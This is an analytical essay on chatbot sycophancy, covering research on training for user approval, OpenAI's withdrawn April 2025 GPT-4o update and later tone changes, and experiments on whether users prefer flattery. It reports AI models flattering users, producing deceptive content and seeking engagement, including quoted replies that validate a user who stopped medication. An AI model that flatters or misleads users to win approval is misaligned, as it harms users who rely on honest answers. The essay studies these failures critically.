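Later experiments broadened the finding but did not settle that question. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Deceptive or otherwise harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Most increases were small in absolute terms. For example, the share of one model's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. In the two exceptions,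 the other model's social media posts contained less disinformation after training.

In a Meta study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart, or "Love" reaction. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on the public, varying only how much these predicted reactions counted in training.

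| Weight on "Love" reactions | Change in reactions from users | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and reactions rose most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. The version with the highest weight also began saying goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant one. Both versions trained on the reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy directly or report whether conversations became shorter. But training for approval had taught the chatbot to try to end conversations, which a company that sells attention would probably not want.

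### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, propose a commercial motive for sycophancy that doesn't depend on ads or on raters who enjoy agreement. In their model, a company publicizes its chatbot's performance on a difficult task. A user asks about something else, without knowing whether the chatbot is equally reliable there. She judges it by its answer, which she sometimes checks against the truth.

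Cheng and Reshidi show that, without checks, a weak chatbot should gain more by contradicting a user's expectations than by confirming them. Because a well-informed source will often contradict expectations, while an honest but poorly informed one stays close to them, bold answers look like expertise and the company gains by exaggerating.

Suppose she expects a tax refund of $1,000 and the chatbot's honest estimate is $1,400. The company does best to multiply the $400 difference by a factor *k*, which solves

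1/*k* − (β_L/β_H)*k* = *a*β_L(*k* − 1)/(1 − β_H)

β_L is the weight that the chatbot's information on this topic deserves relative to the user's expectation, β_H is the weight it would deserve if the chatbot were as good as advertised, and *a* is the share of answers she checks. β_L and β_H are unrelated to the training pressure β above. The left side is the benefit of distorting the answer slightly more to resemble a better chatbot's, and the right side is the damage when a check exposes the distortion. With weights of 0.3 and 0.97 and no checks, *k* is about 1.8 and the chatbot should say $1,720. If she checks a quarter of answers at random, *k* falls to 1.19 and the answer to $1,476, but the answer never falls as far as the honest $1,400.

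The result can reverse if she checks surprising answers more often than expected ones. A check hurts a company with a weak chatbot, even an honest one, because the chatbot's errors are larger than the advertised chatbot's would be. She is now less likely to check answers close to what she expects, so the company gains by moving estimates towards what she already believes. In one example, the chance of a check rises from zero for an answer she fully expects to about a quarter for a very surprising one. The company's best policy is then to make about 85% of the chatbot's estimates sycophantic and still exaggerate the most extreme ones.

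People plausibly check this way, since an answer that confirms a belief gives little reason to look further. The other assumptions are more demanding: the company chooses its policy in advance, the user knows that policy, and a check reveals the exact truth. Cheng and Reshidi also have no evidence that any company reasons like this. Their model makes a testable prediction that sycophancy should vary by topic and fade where a chatbot is nearly as reliable as its maker advertises.

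If they are right, any developer that cares about its reputation would still have a reason to flatter users even if training stopped rewarding agreement. This would be true whether its money comes from advertisers, subscribers or a government. Raters might produce the same effect without any strategy by the company. If they look up only the answers that surprise them, they will catch more errors in answers that contradict the user than in answers that agree.

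### What the developer chooses

Training can make a chatbot sycophantic without explaining why it is still sycophantic when released. The developer decides whose ratings to collect, what to ask the raters, which signals to combine and how much weight to give each one. It can also measure how sycophantic the trained model is and train it again.

Many developers now use language models as raters, which makes some of these choices explicit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Although they hadn't asked for flattery, the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on instructions for 20 values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and repeated the training with instructions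 for the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the instructions promoted the value and 36.9% when they promoted its opposite. The difference was small but had grown throughout training.

A developer can also penalise agreement directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example with the popular myth, the correction subtracts 0.2 points from the agreeable answer, which is exactly the lead that raters gave it. But the developer needs an automatic way to tell when the user is wrong and when an answer endorses the error, and a chatbot under training may learn to exploit gaps in that test.

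Finished chatbots differ widely in how sycophantic they are, which suggests that developers have a good deal of control over it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models from five companies messages written to invite undeserved agreement, and the models gave it at rates ranging from 0.2% to 48%. Preference training evidently does not make any particular level of sycophancy inevitable, though the test used invented users and provides little evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

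Product features also affect sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points on average. It rose by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. Memory of past conversations can bring subscribers back, so a company may have a commercial reason to keep it even if it makes the chatbot more agreeable.

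Selling ads and selling subscriptions can give companies the same financial reason to choose a particular kind of feedback. Han and colleagues chose "Love" reactions partly because they were associated with retention, the share of users who return. A ten-point increase in the proportion of hearts among a new user's reactions was associated with 8% higher odds that the person would still be active in the second week. Meta makes its money from ads, but a company that sells subscriptions also needs people to come back, so it could choose the same signal. OpenAI had no ads in ChatGPT when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o. OpenAI concluded that this change helped weaken the signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check".

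## What caused the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025?

The April 2025 update is unusually well documented for a failure inside an AI company. OpenAI published two explanations within a week of withdrawing it, and employees later told reporters how the company came to release it.

### How the flattering version won

The update changed GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT had used by default since May 2024. OpenAI explained in its second post-mortem, on 2 May, that it usually prepared such updates by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them in one model.

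For this update, engineers built many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI then compared these in an A/B test with a small number of users. Four employees said that one version, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

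HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going and gave over-the-top praise. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI described the objection more mildly. It wrote that some expert testers had found the model slightly off, but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with a Slack channel on the subject, unless the channel was not part of the formal tests. The accounts agree that OpenAI chose to rely on its good test results rather than "the subjective flags of the expert testers."

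### Four days in public

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, when Altman announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that the user "might actually be closer to that than you realize", according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a *Wall Street Journal* article syndicated by To Vima.

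People were baiting the chatbot by then, but some of its answers would have been dangerous if the user had been serious. Georgetown Law cites a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

Altman had agreed with a complaint about "yes-man" behaviour as early as Friday, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025). Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. This was quick because it required no retraining, but Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that a new instruction won't remove flattery that training has built into a model's weights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT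 model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, and the process took about 24 hours. Free users got it first, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*.

### What OpenAI blamed

In its first post-mortem, on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its second, OpenAI explained that it trains its models on several reward signals, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal,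 which had been keeping sycophancy down.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to be candid or flattering before training, and the combined reward favours the candid answer by 0.2 points. With a training pressure (β) of 20, the formula from Shapira and colleagues' idealised model makes the trained chatbot candid about 98% of the time. Then suppose three changes each shift the reward by 0.1 points towards flattery. With any one of them, the chatbot is still candid 88% of the time, and engineers might not notice the drop or might attribute it to a friendlier tone. With two changes it is candid half the time, and with all three only 12%, so testing them one by one would have given little warning of their combined effect.

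The final A/B test did cover the combined model, but it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI was therefore judging the model partly by the same reactions it had used to train it. Such a test can confirm that the training succeeded in pleasing people, but it is poorly suited to showing that this was the wrong goal.

None of the tests OpenAI required before release tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Yet the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", as Georgetown Law noted, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

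OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data to see whether the flattery went away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a similar explanation, that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges users liked, but it comes from OpenAI's internal investigation and so adds little independent support. OpenAI was more cautious about memory, which it had seen make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, also said that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law. The message may have made the flattery worse, which would help explain why editing it on Sunday night did some good.

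### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG, and described its answers as "more balanced". But on the Sunday, Altman had complained about "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", according to Fortune, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not want to go back any further, because GG had improved ChatGPT's performance in maths, science and coding. The company had also noticed odd behaviour before HH existed. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

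OpenAI introduced the thumbs signal in the April update, so it cannot explain why GG was sycophantic. A likelier cause is OpenAI's older practice of training on users' preferences. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that an internal shift towards relying on user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to their *Wall Street Journal* article, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed people two answers to their question millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. OpenAI then trained the model on a distillation of their choices, which staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

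Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on these choices were not much better at science or reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously on LM Arena (also known as Chatbot Arena), a public site where visitors vote by making the same kind of side-by-side choice, it did far better than expected. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. One person who worked on the model said that once a developer has a model of users' preferences, "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score".

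This history makes the April update look less like an isolated mistake, because OpenAI had already been training GPT-4o on its users' choices for about a year when it added a second signal from the same users. OpenAI has not published a comparison of versions trained with and without LUPO, so nobody outside the company can say how much each signal contributed.

The *Journal*'s sources also said that OpenAI tracked GPT-4o's contribution to daily active users on internal dashboards and announced the figures at staff meetings. One person who worked on the model called the increase from user signals "a 'wow' bump". A rise in overall use is weak evidence about flattery, because GPT-4o was improving in other ways at the same time. HH's A/B test is better evidence. It showed that HH brought people back more often, but HH combined its flattering tone with newer data and changes to memory, so people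 may have come back because of the memory changes rather than the flattery.

### Did anyone want a flattering chatbot?

Many of the people suing OpenAI say that it did. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company "deliberately designed GPT-4o to foster emotional dependence". It quotes an exchange from 28 March 2025, four weeks before HH, in which the user asked for help and the chatbot replied, "I'm not going anywhere." PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida's complaint, filed in June 2026, presents sycophancy as a designed feature of the model. Eight more states sued in October. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026) reports that one of them, Arizona, alleged that OpenAI had built ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage prolonged use. The courts have yet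 to examine these allegations.

Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of Model Behavior, told Reddit users just after the rollback that the sycophancy had been unintended and that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Jang had an obvious interest in saying so, but Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, had less of one and reached a similar view. Shear called the behaviour "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls" and said the same thing was happening at Microsoft's Copilot, according to VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy*.

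The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, saying that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement", according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025). Shear and Mowshowitz could both be right, because a company that picks the version people return to most is optimising for engagement even if no one there wants the chatbot to flatter users.

The evidence so far suggests carelessness more than intent. OpenAI wanted a model that users preferred, some of its staff warned that this was risky, and the company went ahead without measuring the risk. No published evidence shows that anyone asked for flattery. More evidence may emerge, because a coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* puts their number at 42. They asked for documents on user engagement, retention and sycophancy,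 among other subjects, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*.

Intent matters less for the business-model hypothesis than it does in court, because the hypothesis only requires firms to choose whatever raises their figures. OpenAI did much the same with HH, even though ChatGPT had no ads.

OpenAI was reportedly already planning to sell ads in 2026, but none of the employees' accounts connects that plan with the choice of HH. HH's training explains how it learned to flatter, and OpenAI's pursuit of growth helps explain why the company released it. It is uncertain how much the return rate mattered, because users also liked HH's answers better and OpenAI might have released it for that reason alone. OpenAI's decision on a version that people liked but returned to less often would have shown which measure the company cared about more.

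Neither explanation accounts very well for HH's tendency to keep people talking. Longer conversations cost OpenAI money, and training on "Love" reactions had made Meta's chatbot less likely to prolong them.

### How much did the backlash change?

OpenAI withdrew HH within four days of starting to release it, although it had done well in the company's own test. Jang said some users had enjoyed its outgoing, emoji-filled personality. OpenAI evidently cared enough about its reputation to withdraw a version with good usage figures, at least when that version was being widely mocked online.

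That protection only works when people notice the flattery. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, said the uproar was due to GPT-4o being "really, really bad at being a sycophant", according to VentureBeat. GG flattered users less blatantly, and it remained the default until August.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results looked good, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight than momentary approval. The most relevant change is letting staff judgment block a launch, since staff were right about HH. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction might not have helped, at least if OpenAI measured it by whether people came back, because HH had done well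 on that too.

By July 2025 OpenAI had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged an independent check of them, according to Georgetown Law. The company later told the *Journal* that it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from having too much influence. But in a December 2025 memo on fighting off competition from Google, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", Schechner and colleagues reported. He believed that OpenAI had by then dealt with the worst effects of this method and could benefit from it. In the memo, he gave a place at the top of LM Arena as an example of success.

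## What happened when OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable?

After the April rollback, a milder version of the flattering GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default for three more months. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back more on delusional ideas. Many users disliked the change. OpenAI's response is a second test of how the company behaved before it had ads, because it had to decide whether to keep a safer product that some customers liked less.

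### What OpenAI said it wanted

On 4 August, days before the launch, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), "Our goal isn't to hold your attention." It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also said it tracked whether people returned each day, week or month, and hoped those who found ChatGPT helpful would "subscribe for the long haul".

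Because OpenAI charged flat prices, it already had reason to want frequent, short visits. The statement may well be sincere, but it did not commit OpenAI to giving up much revenue.

The same is true of the break reminders that OpenAI introduced that day. During long sessions, a pop-up asked whether it was a good time for a break and offered two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Someone who closes the app saves OpenAI some computing and can still come back later. A change that made people come back less often would cost OpenAI more, and GPT-5 may have been such a change.

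### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Users complained that the new model was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and brought the old model back for paying customers. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, he said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it. Altman conceded that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

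The protest is only rough evidence that people wanted flattery. Users also found GPT-5 overcautious and less helpful with simple tasks, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. They had also lost a familiar product overnight, which would annoy users of any product. And people can miss a warm tone without wanting a chatbot to praise bad ideas.

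Most people used ChatGPT for free and had to stay with GPT-5. Anyone attached to GPT-4o now had to pay to use it, so emotional attachment became a reason to subscribe, and OpenAI could earn money from it without showing ads. No published evidence shows that OpenAI planned this, and limiting an extra model to subscribers is an ordinary way to contain costs.

### Code Orange

In October 2025 Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

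Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) also reported that reducing sycophancy had lowered engagement. (Its author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.) The article gives no figures for the drop, and it describes another plausible cause, competition from Google. ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer, while the monthly audience of Google's chatbot, Gemini, had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October. People may have been leaving because Gemini was a better product, not because ChatGPT had become less flattering. An A/B test of the more and less sycophantic models would help separate these explanations, but OpenAI has not published one.

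OpenAI responded partly by letting customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". In mid-October Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". He also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. A November update made the default model warmer and better at following instructions, according to Search Engine Land.

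A personality setting is a reasonable compromise if people differ in what they want, because it lets someone choose a friendly chatbot without imposing one on everybody else. But it can't help a user who picks the friendliest setting because they are lonely and then finds the app hard to stop using. OpenAI still counts that person's daily visits towards its goal.

### Code red

On 1 December Altman raised the alert level to "code red" and told staff that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT", as Fortune (2025) reported. He wanted better personalisation, speed and reliability, and postponed work on advertising, agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Turley said the aim was to make ChatGPT "even more intuitive and personal".

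The same memo asked for "better use of user signals". Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, took this to mean that OpenAI would use feedback to boost engagement even if its models became more sycophantic. That goes further than the reported wording, since user feedback can also reveal slow or useless answers. Still, because a competitor was catching up, Altman was returning to a method that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

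OpenAI delayed its ads to focus on making ChatGPT more appealing, which is important for the business-model hypothesis. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* noted that ads might drive people to other chatbots, and that OpenAI needed strong user numbers to attract investment. In the short run, selling ads conflicted with keeping users, and competition was enough to make the company want a more likeable chatbot.

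A defender of the hypothesis could answer that the delay was brief, since OpenAI announced its first ad test on 16 January 2026, less than seven weeks after the memo. Advertisers would also pay more for a larger audience, so the plan to sell ads may have added to the pressure. But OpenAI would have had good reason to worry about Gemini even if it had never intended to sell ads.

### Adult mode and the end of GPT-4o

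The erotica plan would have reversed a ban on "adult content" that OpenAI imposed on developers in 2021, after it parted ways with Replika. In December 2025 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's apps, told reporters that an "adult mode" would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, according to Platformer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no launch of this mode up to August 2026, although they cover new models more thoroughly than new features. The notes describe stricter rules for teenagers, including a ban on sexualised role-play.

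OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, along with several other old models, including the original GPT-5. It said 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Some of them begged Altman to keep it, and others tried to build their own copies through the developer service, which still offered it. They complained that GPT-5.2, the newest model, had guardrails that discouraged the relationships they had formed with GPT-4o.

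The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because it also counts free users, who couldn't. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that it represents about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its roughly 900 million weekly users, the number is closer to 900,000. Those estimates equal 0.2% to 1.8% of the roughly 50 million consumer subscribers.

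Even so, retiring the model cost OpenAI little. If all of these people had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost between $2 million and $18 million a month, at most about 1% of its revenue. The retirement is therefore weak evidence of how much money OpenAI would give up to protect its users. The earlier removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 was a more expensive test, and OpenAI partly reversed that decision within days.

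### Later changes to the default model

OpenAI kept adjusting the tone of ChatGPT's fast "Instant" models, and not always in the same direction. The descriptions below come from its release notes, except for that of the GPT-5.5 Instant launch, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*.

| Date | Model | Change according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Recognises distress better and points people to crisis services |
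| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More "measured and grounded in tone" |
| Early March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends |
| Mid-March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer needless follow-up questions, more use of past chats, files and email |

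The teasers were plainly engagement-seeking, since a chatbot can include any useful information in its answer. OpenAI reduced them about a month after ads arrived in ChatGPT, so selling ads did not stop the company from making at least one change of this kind. OpenAI did not say how ChatGPT came to use teasers or how often it still did.

The May update could make conversations easier to end by dropping needless questions, but it could also make the chatbot harder to replace by drawing on a user's past chats and email. Axios wrote that the changes could increase people's reliance on the chatbot. Personalisation may also encourage flattery, as it did when Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave models a short profile of the user.

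### The rules on flattery and reliance

OpenAI's Model Spec already required ChatGPT to be useful to people rather than flatter them when the company released the flattering April update, as Fortune noted. In October 2025, the month of Code Orange, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot, even if they think of it as a companion.

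The new section has "root" authority, so neither users nor developers can override it. OpenAI (2025) also ruled that personalisation must never override anything above the lowest level of authority, the "guideline". On paper, someone who selects the friendly personality can change how ChatGPT talks but can't make it encourage them to drop their friends.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new version criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and tells OpenAI's models to consider what the user might think after reflection. For example, before helping to send an angry email, the chatbot can mention that the user might later regret it.

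This comes close to explaining what is wrong with sycophancy, which wins the user's approval now by doing things they would not endorse later. But OpenAI also warns its models against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A hard case would be a lonely adult who has thought about it carefully and still wants a chatbot that talks like GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

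According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules, and style should now depend more on users' preferences. That makes it important to distinguish style from flattery. KIberblick also points to OpenAI's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The April update had already shown that a written rule achieves little if nobody tests for it.

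### How much of the restraint survived?

The best evidence of improvement concerns people in distress. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update of 3 October 2025, and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) presents the results, along with a new benchmark for emotional reliance. OpenAI compared the update with the 15 August version of GPT-5, so the gain came on top of any improvement that version had made over GPT-4o.

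OpenAI chose both the standard and the test, but outside researchers also found progress. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition. A laboratory at MIT found a significant improvement in simulated crises, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

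The weaknesses the researchers found are more relevant to emotional dependence. The Stanford team reported that GPT-5 missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation, and the MIT researchers found that it still handled users' feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly. A chatbot could respond well to someone in crisis and still encourage a habit that grows gradually.

These outside results appeared in November 2025, so they can't show whether the improvements lasted after the later changes in tone. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 gave better answers on suicide, self-harm and mental health, as Platformer noted. OpenAI could evidently make ChatGPT warmer without giving up its work on crises.

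Users got OpenAI to restore some of the tone they had liked in GPT-4o. OpenAI said it considered their preference for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Subscribers also got six more months with GPT-4o, but free users, who make up most of ChatGPT's audience, never got it back. There is no good evidence that the newer models returned to the flattery of April 2025.

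OpenAI probably kept most of its improvements to how ChatGPT handles crises, but it had commercial reasons to do so. By November 2025 it faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and mishandling a suicidal user can cost the company far more than a lost subscription. Ordinary flattery rarely leads to a lawsuit, and the person being flattered may never complain. Commercial pressure to keep ChatGPT safe is therefore weakest where users enjoy the behaviour and the harm is slow.

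## Do users prefer sycophantic chatbots enough for competition to supply them?

OpenAI released the flattering HH version of GPT-4o after users preferred its answers and came back to it more often. If people generally respond to flattery this way, a chatbot that told people they were wrong would lose users to one that agreed with them. Competition would then force every company to flatter its users, whether it sold ads or subscriptions.

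If this argument is right, advertising deserves much less of the blame. But the fact that people enjoy agreement is not enough to support it.

### What would have to be true

Competition would make chatbots more sycophantic only if users wanted more agreement than they already get. Most people who take sugar in their coffee would not want twice as much, and a café that doubled it would lose customers. Similarly, companies have no reason to keep adding validation just because users like some of it.

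The preference would also have to change what people do, because companies earn money when users return, renew or switch from a rival. A high rating for one answer is only weak evidence that they will. The change need not be large, since keeping even slightly more users is valuable and flattery costs almost nothing to add. But if flattery makes the answers worse, users have to like it more than they dislike the drop in quality.

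Finally, users must either not notice the flattery or not mind it. HH did well in OpenAI's test, but within days people were mocking it because they noticed the flattery.

### Evidence that people prefer approval

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the best experimental support for the argument, in three studies with 2,405 people in the United States.

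In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants saw either a reply approving of their actions or one agreeing with the Reddit readers. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour.

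The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
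| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, approval made people rate themselves 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions, and about 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. When participants in the imagined disputes wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

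People did not seem to recognise the approval as flattery. They called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. This supports the argument that competition will supply sycophantic chatbots, because someone who mistakes agreement for impartial advice will choose the flattering chatbot while trying to choose the better adviser. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem, since "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement".

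The weakness is in the comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the instructions for the live chat in a preprint with the same title. One version treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so the second version must have condemned some people who had done little wrong. It is unsurprising that they were less willing to use it again.

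The experiments did not include an ordinary chatbot between the approving version and the critical one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Their approving version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, so the experiments show that people prefer something like today's chatbots to a harsh critic. A company deciding whether to make its chatbot more flattering needs to compare its current chatbot with a more flattering one. The experiments also measured what people said they would do after one exchange, whereas OpenAI's A/B test of HH recorded whether users actually came back.

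### Evidence that people don't want more of it

For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. The decisions included splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, and choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most of the decisions could affect someone's actual pay.

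Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them no chatbot, a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was also told to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The conversations lasted about three minutes, and half used GPT-4o and half GPT-5.2.

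The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, and the extra instruction increased this to 77%.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one in a later task. Conlon and Schwardmann acted on one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, so people had some reason to answer honestly.

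| Outcome | Average | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

The effects of sycophancy are tiny, and the evidence that it reduces reuse is weak. But with a standard error of 0.8 points, the true effect on reuse probably lies between a loss of about three points and no change, so sycophancy is unlikely to have made participants more willing to use the chatbot again. They cared more about which model they got. A company competing for these people would have done better to improve its model than to make it more agreeable.

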